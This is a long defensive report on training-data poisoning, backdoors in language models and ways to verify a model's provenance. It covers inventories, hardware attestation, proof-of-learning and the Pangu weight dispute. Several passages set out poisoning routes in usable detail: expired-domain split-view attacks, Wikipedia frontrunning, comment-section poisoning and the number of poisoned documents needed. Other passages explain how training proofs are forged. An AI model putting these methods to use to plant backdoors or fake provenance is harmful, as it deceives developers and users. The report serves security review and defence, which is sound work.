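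In their headline result, the largest model produced the malicious command for 92.7 percent of prompts containing the trigger. A prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts included the command, and the rate for a single attempt was 50.9 percent. The poison made up 0.1 percent of the training text, or roughly 500,000 documents. With 250 poisoned documents, all five of their runs scored zero after post-training. With 2,500, one run of the largest model produced the command for 1.4 percent of prompts, again with 32 attempts at each.

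The figure of 250 therefore applies to the gibberish attack and is not a general threshold. It is unclear from Hu and colleagues' results whether the number of documents needed for a harder behaviour also stays constant as models grow, because they ran each low-dose test only once, and 50,000 documents with the same trigger gave scores of 0.6, 20.8 and 0.8 percent at three model sizes.

The thresholds differ in fine-tuning experiments. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 runs meant to teach an agent a hidden action. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those examples made up almost half of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) covers adapters, small sets of extra weights that users add to an existing model. The larger of the two models tested needed fewer poisoned examples.

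The evidence on model size conflicts. Hu and colleagues found that their attack grew stronger with size. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted a preference for one company over a competitor. Larger models kept less of that preference after fine-tuning. The smallest, with 65 million weights, kept about 40 percent of the effect, and a model with 709 million kept under 15 percent. The behaviours differ, since a preference has no trigger, and the models in both experiments were far smaller than the leading commercial ones. A reviewer can't assume that a model is safe because it is large, or that fine-tuning has removed any poisoning from the original data.

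### How poison gets into a dataset

Souly and colleagues put the documents into the training data themselves. Anthropic points out that this step is harder for real attackers than producing enough documents, since anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, describes two ways to poison training datasets. One is the split-view attack, which works on public datasets that are only lists of web addresses, because each user downloads the contents again. The attacker buys an expired domain on the list and puts new content at the old addresses, so later users download something the dataset's curator never saw. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites a price of about $60 for control of 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of the roughly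 400 million captioned images it lists. The attack doesn't change the list, so a digest of the list would still match.

The other method, frontrunning, exploits datasets built from scheduled snapshots of a site such as Wikipedia. The attacker edits pages shortly before the snapshot, which keeps the edits even if volunteers undo them within minutes. Souly and colleagues quote an estimate from the 2023 paper that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's tokens.

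Graf and colleagues examined poisoning through web page comment sections, which requires no purchase or timing. They found comments on 3.4 percent of pages in a sample from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use for training data. To avoid harming real sites, they inserted poisoned comments into saved copies of the pages and processed the copies as a developer would. Text extraction kept 71.9 percent of the comments, and 5.5 percent of the extracted pages passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplying the three figures gives an overall survival rate of 0.13 percent.

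At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the final dataset would have to comment on roughly 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated tools. But the estimate combines two experiments that used texts of very different lengths. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, while the documents in the gibberish experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments would contain far less poisoned text. Nobody has yet taken an attack from a public comment box to a working backdoor in a large model.

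### What a reviewer could learn from an inventory

Suppose the 13-billion-parameter model in the 2025 experiment had been a commercial release with a careful training-data inventory. The inventory would have listed the web crawl's name, date, size and digest. If an employee had added the 250 documents after the data team computed the digest, a reviewer who hashed the stored dataset would have found a mismatch. If the documents had already been on the web before the crawl, the digest would have matched, because the team would have hashed them with the rest of the data. The recorded size wouldn't have revealed them either, since 420,000 tokens are too few to notice in a total of 260 billion.

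The reviewer would then have had to read the data. If a document averages 1,000 tokens, the dataset holds 260 million documents. If the reviewer drew one million of them at random, each poisoned document would have a 1 in 260 chance of being in the sample.

```
chance that all 250 poisoned documents escape:  (1 - 1/260)^250  = about 0.38
chance of drawing at least one:                 1 - 0.38         = about 0.62
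```

A 95 percent chance would require a sample of about 3.1 million documents. At one minute per document, a person would need more than eight working years to read even one million, so software would have to do most of the reading.

A reviewer who draws a poisoned document may also fail to recognize it. If the reviewer recognizes each one with a probability of one half, the chance of detecting at least one drops from 62 to 38 percent. The gibberish documents would look strange, though web crawls contain plenty of broken text. The most effective documents in Hu and colleagues' experiment took the form of ordinary changelogs, forum answers and manuals. One was a note on a software change which mentioned that a certain file path now starts an installation script, and a reviewer would have little reason to stop at it.

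The calculation also assumes that the reviewer draws documents one at a time from the whole dataset. Companies store their data in large files, and it is quicker to open a few files and read them through. If all 250 poisoned documents were in one file and the reviewer opened one file in every 260, the chance of finding any would be 0.4 percent. An inventory should therefore record whether the team shuffled the documents before dividing them into files.

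Sampling works much better on fine-tuning data. If 250 of 100,000 examples are poisoned, a random sample of 1,200 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. A reviewer with limited time should start with the fine-tuning data, especially because outside contractors often write it.

Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned documents before the defender inspects the data and the model. The company that trained the model has this advantage, but an outside reviewer has it only if the company kept the data and allows access to it.

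### Contents of a good inventory entry

This invented entry has the details that a reviewer needs:

```
name        gardening-forum-text
source      archive supplied by the forum's owner
collected   14 March 2026
version     export 2026-03
digest      SHA-256 of the archive, and of each file in it
filters     English only; duplicates removed; 41% of documents dropped
licence     CC BY 4.0, with a copy of the text
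used in     pretraining, one pass, shuffled before splitting
```

The date and version let a reviewer check whether the data predates a known attack. The filters affect which kinds of poison survive. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting web text with a model, a common way of cleaning it, removed the gibberish poison but left about two-thirds of the planted false claims.

A dataset's licence matters to security only indirectly, as a clue to where the data came from, and a licence label is weak evidence even of the licence. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) examined 1,015 datasets labelled with common open-source licences and found the full licence text in only 3.5 percent of them.

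The digest is the most valuable field, but it also takes the most work to use. For a dataset that is a list of addresses, the curator can publish a digest of each page or image beside its address. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from a group that sets standards for tracing media files, describes signed dataset records in this form. Someone who downloads the data later can reject anything that has changed, which stops split-view attacks. It doesn't stop frontrunning, because the poison was already there when the curator computed the digest. The reviewer should also check the hash function, since one sample entry in the C2PA guidance names SHA-1, which is broken, like MD5.

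Digests are easy to compute, but a harmless change to a page, such as a new advertisement, a corrected spelling or a resized image, produces a new digest just as an attack does. If a fifth of the pages have changed since the curator visited them, a user who rejects every mismatch discards a fifth of the dataset to remove what may be a few hundred poisoned pages. Accepting mismatches leaves the user unprotected. Hashing only the extracted text avoids false alarms from advertisements and page layout, but not from edits to the text. It is more reliable for the curator to store and distribute a copy of everything, if the curator can pay for the storage and has the right to redistribute other people's work.

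### CycloneDX, SPDX and the EU summary

Companies can publish an inventory in standard formats such as CycloneDX and SPDX. Both are formats for a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software, and both now cover models and datasets. The European Union's AI Act separately requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template the European Commission issued in July 2025.

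| | CycloneDX | SPDX 3 | EU public summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Tracking components and their known flaws | Tracking components, origins and licences | Helping copyright holders and others exercise their rights |
| Datasets | Listed in the model's card, or as separate components | Separate entries, linked to the model as "trained on" | Large public datasets by name, other sources by category |
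| Web pages | As much detail as the author chooses | As much detail as the author chooses | The top 10 percent of domains by amount of content, fewer for small companies |
| Size | No dedicated field | Exact size, optional | Broad bands |
| Digests | Optional | Optional | None |
| Filters | Free text, or a description of the build process | Dedicated fields for collection and preprocessing | A description of steps on copyright and illegal content |

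The two bills of materials are more useful for security because they have a field for each dataset's digest. The digest is optional, so a file can meet either standard without any, and a reviewer has to check the fields rather than just confirm that a bill of materials exists. The file also needs a signature, which SPDX 2.3 files lack, according to C2PA. CycloneDX allows a signature inside the file, and a publisher can sign any file separately.

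The EU summary would have helped little against the 250 documents. The middle of the template's three size bands for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so the experiment's 260 billion tokens would fall in the same band as a dataset almost 40 times as large. An attacker who used small websites could stay outside the top 10 percent of domains, so the summary might not mention any of those sites. The summary can still help in a review if it contradicts another record. For example, if it lists a large public dataset that is missing from the bill of materials, the reviewer should ask the company to explain.

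### How many models declare their data

Most public models have no inventory to examine. Jewitt and colleagues collected the metadata of all 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face in August 2025. Uploaders had named a training dataset in the site's dataset field for only 136,890 models (7.1 percent). They had named an earlier model as the base for 29.6 percent.

The models behind the 7.1 percent figure include many abandoned experiments. When Jewitt and colleagues kept only models with at least one "like", together with the models these were built on, they could link about 26 percent to a dataset, counting datasets inherited from an earlier model. Both figures also miss developers who describe their data in a paper or in the text of the model card. However, the field requires only a name, which is far less than the entry above provides. The smaller group contained 12,514 different dataset references,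 and the researchers could not match almost a fifth of them to a dataset on the site (10,193 were matched).

When a model has no declared data, a reviewer should record the origin of its behaviour as unknown, which isn't evidence of poisoning.

### Searching the weights for a backdoor

Without the training data, a reviewer can't count on finding a backdoor by examining the weights. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, a 2022 paper by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues, shows why, using the example of a hypothetical bank that pays a contractor to train a model for deciding on loans. The contractor wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few minor details in it.

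In one version, the contractor adds a signature check to the model. The model reverses its decision when the minor details of an application contain a valid digital signature made with the contractor's private key. Nobody without the key can find such an application by trying different inputs, provided that nobody can forge the signatures. Trust in signed releases depends on the same assumption. However, someone who reads the weights might notice the signature check.

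The paper's other version can't be detected even by a full inspection of the weights, but it applies to a much narrower group of models. In some simple methods, a program fills most of the model with random numbers and trains only the final layer. The contractor follows the method honestly, on clean data, but hides a secret pattern in the "random" numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no practical computation can distinguish this model from an honestly trained one, even with all the weights and training data. The proof assumes that a particular mathematical problem, related to those behind some modern encryption, is as hard as cryptographers think. It doesn't cover today's language models, in which training adjusts all the weights.

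If those assumptions hold, no inspection method can be guaranteed to find every backdoor in every kind of model. Inspection may still find ordinary backdoors made by less careful attackers. A training-data inventory would not help against the bank's contractor, because the data was clean.

Poisoning gives an attacker less power than the contractor has. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors whose trigger condition reaches the model only through the labels on poisoned examples. If a training procedure can teach the condition to a model from those examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the condition too. The attacker therefore cannot install a condition that is too hard for the defender to learn. Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with the proof.

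This result is of limited use to a read-only reviewer, because the defender needs many inputs that trigger the backdoor, and a reviewer who had them would already know the backdoor existed. Kaneko states that reconstructing a trigger condition is a different problem from detecting a backdoor. The method also involves training a model, which a read-only review rules out. The reviewer therefore has only the records to work with, and an inventory is useful only with evidence that the training run used the listed data. The Atlas prototype was designed to provide that evidence.

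## Recording the training run: the Atlas prototype

A signature on a finished weights file provides no evidence of how the publisher trained the model. The signing software needs only the file, so the signature is equally valid whether the weights came from the listed datasets, other data or a competitor's model. A reviewer can't reconstruct the training process from the weights either. Two runs of the same recipe produce different weights if they start from different random numbers (Nguyen, Dagher et al., *SciCheck*, 2026), so a recipe has no single correct digest. The evidence has to come from records made during training.

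### What a training record needs

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) lists what a developer could record about a run: the datasets, with their digests and sampling rules; the commit of the training code; the installed software; settings such as the learning rate; the processor type and drivers; and the start and end times. The developer would sign these claims and attach them to the digest of the finished weights. A digest of each checkpoint is a useful addition, because a verifier repeating part of the run needs to know that the stored checkpoints haven't changed.

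Each record also has to connect to the one before it. In this invented example, short codes stand for digests:

| Record | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Data cleaning | Raw archive 3f1, filter code 88c | Dataset d41 |
| Pretraining | Dataset d41, training code 5ea, settings b70, software environment 19d | Weights 7be |
| Fine-tuning | Weights 7be, dataset c09, training code 5ea, settings e26, software environment 19d | Weights a52 |
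| Release manifest | | Weights a52 |

A reviewer starts from a52 in the manifest and follows the codes upwards. The trail through 7be and d41 reaches the raw archive without a break. No record lists dataset c09 as an output, so the reviewer knows which file the fine-tuning used but not where it came from.

A company could type out such a table in an afternoon without training anything, and its signature would still be valid. The records are more convincing if the company can't easily write them itself.

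### How Atlas measures, signs, logs and verifies

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a prototype from Intel Labs for companies that train models on a cloud provider's computers. The provider installs a program called the attestation client alongside the training pipeline. Before each step begins, the client hashes every incoming file, such as a dataset or starting weights, and has a verification service check it. The client also checks the software on the machine. While the step runs, it tracks changes to the data, weights and settings.

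At the end of the step, the client writes a "transformation attestation" with the digests of all inputs and outputs and a description of the system that ran the step. The client signs it with a key from a trusted execution environment, processor hardware that isolates a program and signs a statement of which program it loaded. The attestation also contains a hash of the earlier attestation for each input that passed the check, so rewriting an early attestation would break every link after it.

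The client then sends the attestation to a transparency log, which Spoczynski and colleagues built by extending Sigstore's. The log's software rejects entries without valid signatures and measurements. The log also holds "golden values", the digests that known good files and system components should have.

The verification service first confirms that the expected parties signed the records and that the digests match the golden values. It then compares the recorded software and operations with the hardware's signed statements. Finally, it follows the chain of earlier attestations as far back as the verifier's policy requires.

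Golden values work well for a public dataset because its curator can publish a digest in advance. Newly trained weights have no golden value until the run produces them. A verifier can therefore use the log to check that later copies match the run's output, but has no earlier digest to check the output itself against.

It also matters who runs each part. Spoczynski and colleagues expect both model vendors and independent parties to run the logs. Their threat model treats the log as trusted and the model's producer as a possible attacker, so a vendor that ran the log for its own model would be both trusted and a possible attacker. For ease of implementation, the prototype puts the verification service in the client that collects the records. A reviewer should ask for a log and a verifier that neither the vendor nor its cloud provider controls.

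### The case studies and the threat model

Spoczynski and colleagues tested Atlas on two fine-tuning pipelines. One adapted BERT, a widely used language model. The other ran on Intel Xeon processors and adapted a BGE reranker, a model that sorts search results by relevance, with versions built on Gemma-2B and MiniCPM-2B. Atlas added less than 8 percent to the training time in every test, and writing the records accounted for most of that in the BERT pipeline. Verification time grew in proportion to model size, and caching and parallel processing cut it by up to half.

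Spoczynski and colleagues acknowledge that these figures are preliminary. The figures are not broken down by model, so a reader cannot use them to estimate the overhead for a larger one. Both pipelines also started from an existing pretrained model, so the chain of records began with a downloaded file and did not cover that model's original training.

The threat model covers a dishonest cloud provider, model hub and producer, who may work together. They aim to obtain a genuine signature on an altered file. Spoczynski and colleagues assume that the hardware and cryptography have no known flaws. They exclude physical attacks and side-channel attacks, in which someone infers secrets from signals such as a program's timing. They argue informally that the prototype has a suitable defence against each threat, but they did not test this by attacking it.

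Like a training-data inventory, Atlas would not detect the 250 poisoned documents if they were already in the web crawl. The client would hash them with the rest of the data and sign an accurate record of the poisoned run.

### What trusted hardware signs

Attestation by a trusted execution environment begins when the processor starts an isolated virtual machine. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the hardware encrypts the machine's memory with keys that the cloud provider's operating system never holds. It also computes a digest of the software loaded at launch, called a measurement, and signs it. The certificates for that signature can be traced back to the manufacturer. *EnclaveX* (2026) calls the signed report from Intel's version a quote. A remote verifier checks the quote's signature and compares the measurement with the value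 expected for the approved program.

The verifier has to trust the manufacturer to have designed the isolation properly and protected its signing keys. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) warn in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* that clients lose all guarantees if an attacker extracts the attestation key from even one GPU. The verifier also needs a reliable source for the expected measurement. Ideally, an outsider has built the program from its published source code and obtained the same value, because a measurement that only the vendor can explain identifies a program whose contents the verifier doesn't know.

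The measurement is taken at launch, so even a correct one does not cover the data the program reads afterward. The program can hash that data and sign the digests along with its other output, as the Atlas client does. The verifier then knows which data the program read, but not whether the data was safe. TanStack's release workflow had the same weakness, because it ran as written but restored a poisoned cache.

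Settings and scripts can also be inputs. If the measured software consists of an operating system and Python, and it reads the training script from a disk after starting, the measurement will be the same for every script. A reviewer should therefore check that the measurement covers the script and settings, or that the attestation lists their digests separately.

Large models are trained on GPUs, which the prototype's Intel hardware does not cover. Spoczynski and colleagues name GPU attestation as an open problem. NVIDIA's newer GPUs have a confidential mode, and *EnclaveX* explains that a verifier can confirm that a device is a genuine NVIDIA Hopper GPU running in that mode.

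Recent papers conflict on whether this works for several GPUs at once. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) states that current products do not support it. But *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (July 2026) describes assigning several GPUs to one confidential virtual machine, and the Blackwell paper from August describes encrypted links between GPUs. The April claim relies on an older source and seems out of date for a single machine. Its wider point still holds, because training a leading model takes hundreds or thousands of processors. A verifier would need a statement from every machine and protection for the traffic between machines. Atlas leaves distributed training to future work.

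*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) takes a different approach for older GPUs. The trusted processor keeps the model's state, sends the heavy calculations to an ordinary GPU, and then repeats a random selection of them to catch false results.

### Google's demonstration and the IETF draft

Google engineers had tried a simpler method in 2023. They treated training as a software build and ran it in a GitHub workflow, which produced SLSA provenance for a small image-recognition model. That provenance does not have to include a digest of the training data, and the method suits only models that a hosted build service can train. Two years later, Spoczynski and colleagues wrote that SLSA was beginning to see some use for fine-tuning.

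The current proposal for a common format is *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). It describes a chain of signed records from the training data to each answer that a hosted model produces. The developer signs the root of a Merkle tree of hashes of the training documents, and can then prove that a document was in the data without disclosing the rest. This would help a reviewer who knows of a poisoned web page, although the tree has no equally short proof that a document was absent.

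The next record, for the weights, has fields for the hash of the data record and the name of the training run, but none for the training code, settings, software environment, starting weights or checkpoints. The link between the data and the weights therefore depends on trusting the signer, which is the same weakness as in a typed table. Hardware attestation enters the chain only at deployment, after training.

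Sharif is the draft's only author. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) describes it as an individual Internet-Draft, meaning a personal submission and not the work of an IETF group. The version of 31 March 2026 was due to expire on 2 October unless Sharif renewed or replaced it. A vendor who claims to follow "the IETF standard" for model attestation is referring to a proposal, and a reviewer should check for a newer version. A separate draft that the IETF (2026) posted in February defines fields that a hardware attestation could use to report the integrity of a model's weights and the provenance of its training data.

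### Repeating part of the training

A verifier can also test a training record by repeating part of the training. In the procedure introduced in *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), the developer saves checkpoints of the weights at regular intervals during training, along with the settings, a list of the examples used in each step and signatures of those examples. The verifier later loads a checkpoint, repeats the steps up to the next checkpoint and measures how far the new weights are from the saved ones. A small distance supports the developer's account of that segment.

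The starting weights need a separate check. If the developer claims they were random, a statistical test can show whether they fit the claimed distribution. If they came from an earlier model, that model needs its own proof, and so on back to randomly initialized weights.

The cost depends on how often the developer saves a checkpoint. For a model with 7 billion weights of two bytes each, trained for 100,000 steps with a checkpoint every 100 steps:

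```
checkpoints saved:        100,000 / 100    = 1,000
storage:                  1,000 x 14 GB    = 14,000 GB
10 segments repeated:     10 x 100 steps   = 1,000 steps (1% of the run)
```

The storage needed is higher in practice, because resuming training from a checkpoint also requires the internal state of the training algorithm. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) points out that repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, and that developers would probably refuse to reveal their data, weights and settings to a verifier.

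Weights from a repeated training run rarely match the originals exactly, because computers round after each addition and different processors add numbers in a different order. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right. Each 0.4 is rounded away, leaving 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8 and then 101. Srivastava and colleagues found that models trained on three types of NVIDIA GPU diverged even with the same software version, random seed and deterministic settings. Verifiers therefore allow some distance between the two sets of weights.

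Forgers can exploit that tolerance. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), who include several of the procedure's inventors, constructed false proofs that passed verification and took a fraction of the computation of earlier forgeries. Nobody could model the rounding noise well enough to set the tolerance correctly. The original procedure also saved time by checking only the largest changes in the weights, so a forger who knew this could steer the verifier towards chosen segments. Fang and colleagues concluded that a provably robust version would require a better understanding of how deep learning works.

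Srivastava and colleagues addressed the rounding problem by having the trainer calculate with extra digits, round the results and record the direction of rounding wherever two machines might round differently. An auditor with a different GPU can then reproduce the weights exactly by repeating the entire run with the same rounding decisions. The auditor compares hashes of the checkpoints, and if the final hashes differ, the auditor and trainer use binary search to find the first mismatch, which takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 checkpoints. The method worked on models with up to 117 million weights. A cryptographic proof of correct training would let the auditor avoid repeating the run, but Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that took 22 minutes for one batch of 16 inputs.

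SciCheck, the system by Nguyen and colleagues, selects segments at random for the verifier to repeat after the developer has committed to the checkpoints by publishing a Merkle root. If the developer faked a tenth of the run, ten random segments would all miss the faked part with a probability of 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. With 29 segments, this drops below 5 percent. But a developer who altered a single segment to plant a backdoor would have escaped detection in 88 to 98.5 percent of cases, depending on the model. These tests used models with at most about 500,000 weights and only one simple method of faking a run. The full procedure required 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the model, mainly because the verifier also trained a reference model.

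The procedures so far take the list of training examples as given. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) try to verify the list itself, an approach they call proof-of-training-data. The developer commits to a random seed in advance, so that nobody can choose one later to support a false account of the training run. The verifier uses the fact that a model briefly performs unusually well on examples it has just processed. If the developer lists a batch that the run never used, the next checkpoint should not show this effect on that batch.

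Choi and colleagues report that their checks caught every known attack on proof-of-learning. Srivastava and colleagues object that the temporary effect may not always occur. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) adds that the method does not apply when the data is not fully known before training, as in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts at a task. This is a serious restriction because developers now use reinforcement learning on most leading language models. The same paper's list of problems for future research includes proving that a model was *not* trained on a given dataset.

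### Exact repetition and use at scale

Since 2024, researchers have made exact repetition more practical. *Verde* (2025) describes a library that fixes the order of additions on every device. *Hawkeye* (2026) reproduces the matrix multiplications of NVIDIA GPUs bit for bit on an ordinary processor, provided the verifier knows which GPU did the original work. *CertiSum* (2026) reports identical training states on AMD and NVIDIA hardware, often at higher speed than with a common training format that lacks this property. If two machines produce identical bits, the verifier can set the tolerance to zero, which removes the noise that Fang and colleagues exploited.

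*OPEN-1B* (2026) is the closest thing to a public demonstration. It comes with software for auditing any step of a language model's pretraining on NVIDIA GPUs, ordinary processors or Apple computers. Among commercial systems, *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes DeepSeek-V4's training system as deterministic from end to end. DeepSeek could therefore repeat its own steps exactly, but an outsider would also need the data, the checkpoints and suitable hardware.

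None of these cases involves a large commercial model with a signed, hardware-backed record of its whole training run, and no public example of one seems to exist as of October 2026. Tan and colleagues wrote in March that developers rarely bound their claims about training to the files cryptographically.

### Reading the results of someone else's re-run

A read-only reviewer can't do any of these re-runs, because repeating even one segment requires running the training code and having the checkpoints, data and GPUs. The reviewer can, however, examine a signed report from a verifier who had them.

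The report should give the number of segments and explain how the verifier chose them. The reviewer can then calculate the chance of missing a faked part, as in the SciCheck example. The transparency log should show that the developer committed to the checkpoints before the verifier chose the segments. If the developer knew the segments in advance, honest results for those segments reveal little about the rest of the run. The reviewer should also compare the data digests in the report with the training-data inventory, because repeating a step on poisoned data will still produce matching weights.

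The last check is whether the segments belong to the released model. Each segment's final weights should have the same digest as the next segment's starting weights, and the last digest should match the release manifest. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that SciCheck as described does not require this, so a developer could submit segments from one run and release the weights of another. Most public models come with no such report or checkpoint digests, so outsiders who doubt a developer's account of the training have to look for evidence in the weights.

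## Weights of disputed origin: the Pangu Pro MoE case

In July 2025 a little-known group accused Huawei of building its language model Pangu Pro MoE on the weights of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B and presenting the result as original work. Huawei denied it. Outsiders could download both sets of weights but had none of Huawei's training records, so the argument depended on statistics.

An undeclared base model matters to security because a model built on it can inherit its flaws, including any backdoor. The new model's training-data inventory would cover only the later training. If someone found a backdoor in the base model, a reviewer would have no reason to check the new model for it.

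### The allegation and the denial

Huawei published Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June 2025. It has 72 billion weights and is a "mixture of experts", a model with many parallel blocks that uses only some of them for each token. On 4 July an account named HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), which alleged that Huawei had "upcycled" Qwen by copying the weights of a smaller, ordinary model into a larger structure and training from there.

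Each layer of a language model has four attention matrices (Q, K, V and O), which control how the model relates words to one another. Yoon and colleagues computed the standard deviation of each matrix, which measures how widely its numbers spread. This gave them four curves per model, from the first layer to the last. They then calculated the correlation between the curves of two models. A correlation of 1 means that the curves rise and fall together.

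For Pangu and Qwen 2.5 14B, the correlations were 0.867 (Q), 0.928 (K), 0.939 (V) and 0.973 (O), for an average of 0.927. Most other pairs among the twelve models compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7, though some pairs within the Qwen family reached 0.9.

The accusers also found a notice in Huawei's published code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group", according to zhangxinyue (2025) on TMTPost. Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports Huawei's reply that it had referenced other open-source code in line with the relevant standards. The notice is good evidence of borrowed code, but a team can use borrowed code to train its own weights.

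Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab stated on 5 July that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to a Reuters report carried by The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The technology site The Decoder adds that Huawei claimed to have trained the model from scratch on its own Ascend chips. It also reports that the HonestAGI analysis had disappeared from GitHub, although the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine kept a copy.

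Nobody seems to have established who the accusers are. The paper lists six names and one shared email address, while zhangxinyue reports that an unnamed author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica. Some of the coverage also came from an interested party, since Alibaba owns the South China Morning Post, as the newspaper discloses in *Huawei defends AI models as home-grown after whistle-blowers raise red flags*. The accusers' anonymity doesn't affect the correlations, because anyone with the files can recompute them. It matters more for the paper's claim that Pangu's main contributors were "probably aware of their misconduct", which no analysis of the weights could support.

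### How much a correlation of 0.927 proves

Two curves can correlate strongly just because they share a trend. The lists 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, 3, 4, 6 have a correlation of 0.99 because both rise. If training usually makes the spread of the weights grow or shrink with depth, unrelated models will have similar curves. Yoon and colleagues report checking their correlations for statistical significance, but such a check can only show that a correlation differs from zero, not that two models have a common origin.

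*Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) tried the same statistic on models with known histories. Independently trained models and models from the same series (one developer and recipe, different sizes) had overlapping scores, including around 0.92. Nine pairs in which one model was a further-trained version of the other scored 0.999 or higher. Pangu's 0.927 is closer to the overlapping scores than to those of the nine pairs. The comparison is rough because Chen and colleagues rescaled their scores and none of the nine pairs involved upcycling. It is also a criticism of the method in general, not a finding about Pangu.

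Other results favour the accusers' method. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) compared five methods on LeaFBench, a public benchmark of model pairs, and the accusers' method classified 99.6 percent of the pairs correctly. But the paper notes that the benchmark has no enlarged models, and Huawei is accused of enlarging one. Yoon and colleagues offer only one known case of such enlargement, called upcycling, for comparison, an Alibaba model built from a smaller Qwen.

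The correlation was therefore a good reason to investigate, but too weak to support an accusation of plagiarism. The question was still open in the February 2026 version of Zhang and Goldstein's paper, which lists Pangu Pro MoE under "models of unclear origin" and warns against using the method for direct accusations.

### Testing whether two sets of weights are independent

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that needs no threshold drawn from earlier cases. The test measures the evidence against the null hypothesis that the two sets of weights are statistically independent. The weights are independent if each developer started from its own random weights, even if both used the same training data.

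The test relies on the order of a model's hidden units, the thousands of intermediate values that each layer computes. A developer could swap unit 17 with unit 2,000, along with their connections, and the model would give exactly the same answers. When a model is trained from scratch, its starting weights are random, and so is which unit takes on which role. There is therefore no reason to expect two separately trained models to have similar units in the same positions. Fine-tuning adjusts each unit where it is, so unit 17 of the new model still resembles unit 17 of the old one.

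To run the test, a reviewer measures the distance between the two models' weights, then repeatedly shuffles the hidden units of one model and measures again. If the models are independent, the original order should bring the weights no closer than a random one. The p-value is the proportion of orders, counting the original, that bring the weights at least as close as the original order does.

In this invented example, each model has four hidden units with one weight each:

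```
hidden unit              1    2    3    4
model A                  2    9    5    7
model B                  3    9    4    7
squared difference       1    0    1    0      total 2

A shuffled to            5    9    2    7
squared difference       4    0    4    0      total 8
```

Four units have 24 possible orders, and only the original order gives a total of 2 or less. If the models were independent, a match this close would occur in 1 of 24 comparisons on average, which is a p-value of about 0.04.

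This does not mean there is a 96 percent chance that the models are related. Suppose a reviewer tests 2,400 pairs, of which 24 are related, and flags every pair with a p-value of 1/24 or less. Even if the test catches all 24, the reviewer will also flag about 99 of the 2,376 unrelated pairs, so only about a fifth of the flagged pairs are related.

A much smaller p-value removes that problem but still shows only that the weights are not independent. Model B may come from A, A from B, or both from a third model, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't distinguish these cases. Two models that started from the same random numbers would also fail the test. Whether anyone did something wrong depends on the licence and on what the developer claimed.

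### Error rates on real models

With 99 random shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/100. Zhu and colleagues therefore also used a faster method. It pairs each hidden unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, checks whether the paired units have the same positions, and combines the results from all layers.

They tested 21 models that share the structure of Meta's 7-billion-weight Llama, making 210 pairs. The faster method gave extremely small p-values for all 69 related pairs. One of the related models, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2.

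The reviewer sets the rate of false alarms by choosing a p-value threshold. At 0.05, the test wrongly flags about one independent pair in 20. Zhu and colleagues checked this on two models that they trained on the same data from different random weights. They ran four tests at each of four stages of training. One of the 16 p-values, 0.027, was below 0.05, and chance alone would produce an average of 0.8 such results.

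This exact test requires two models with the same architecture, and Pangu's differs from Qwen's. A second version from Zhu and colleagues works across architectures. It pairs the two models' hidden units twice, using a different set of signals inside each layer each time, and checks whether the pairings agree. The result is not guaranteed to be a valid p-value, though it behaved like one on 141 independent model pairs. The test also identified which layers Meta kept when it cut Llama 3.1 8B down to make Llama 3.2 3B. But it requires running both models on sample text, so it falls outside a read-only review.

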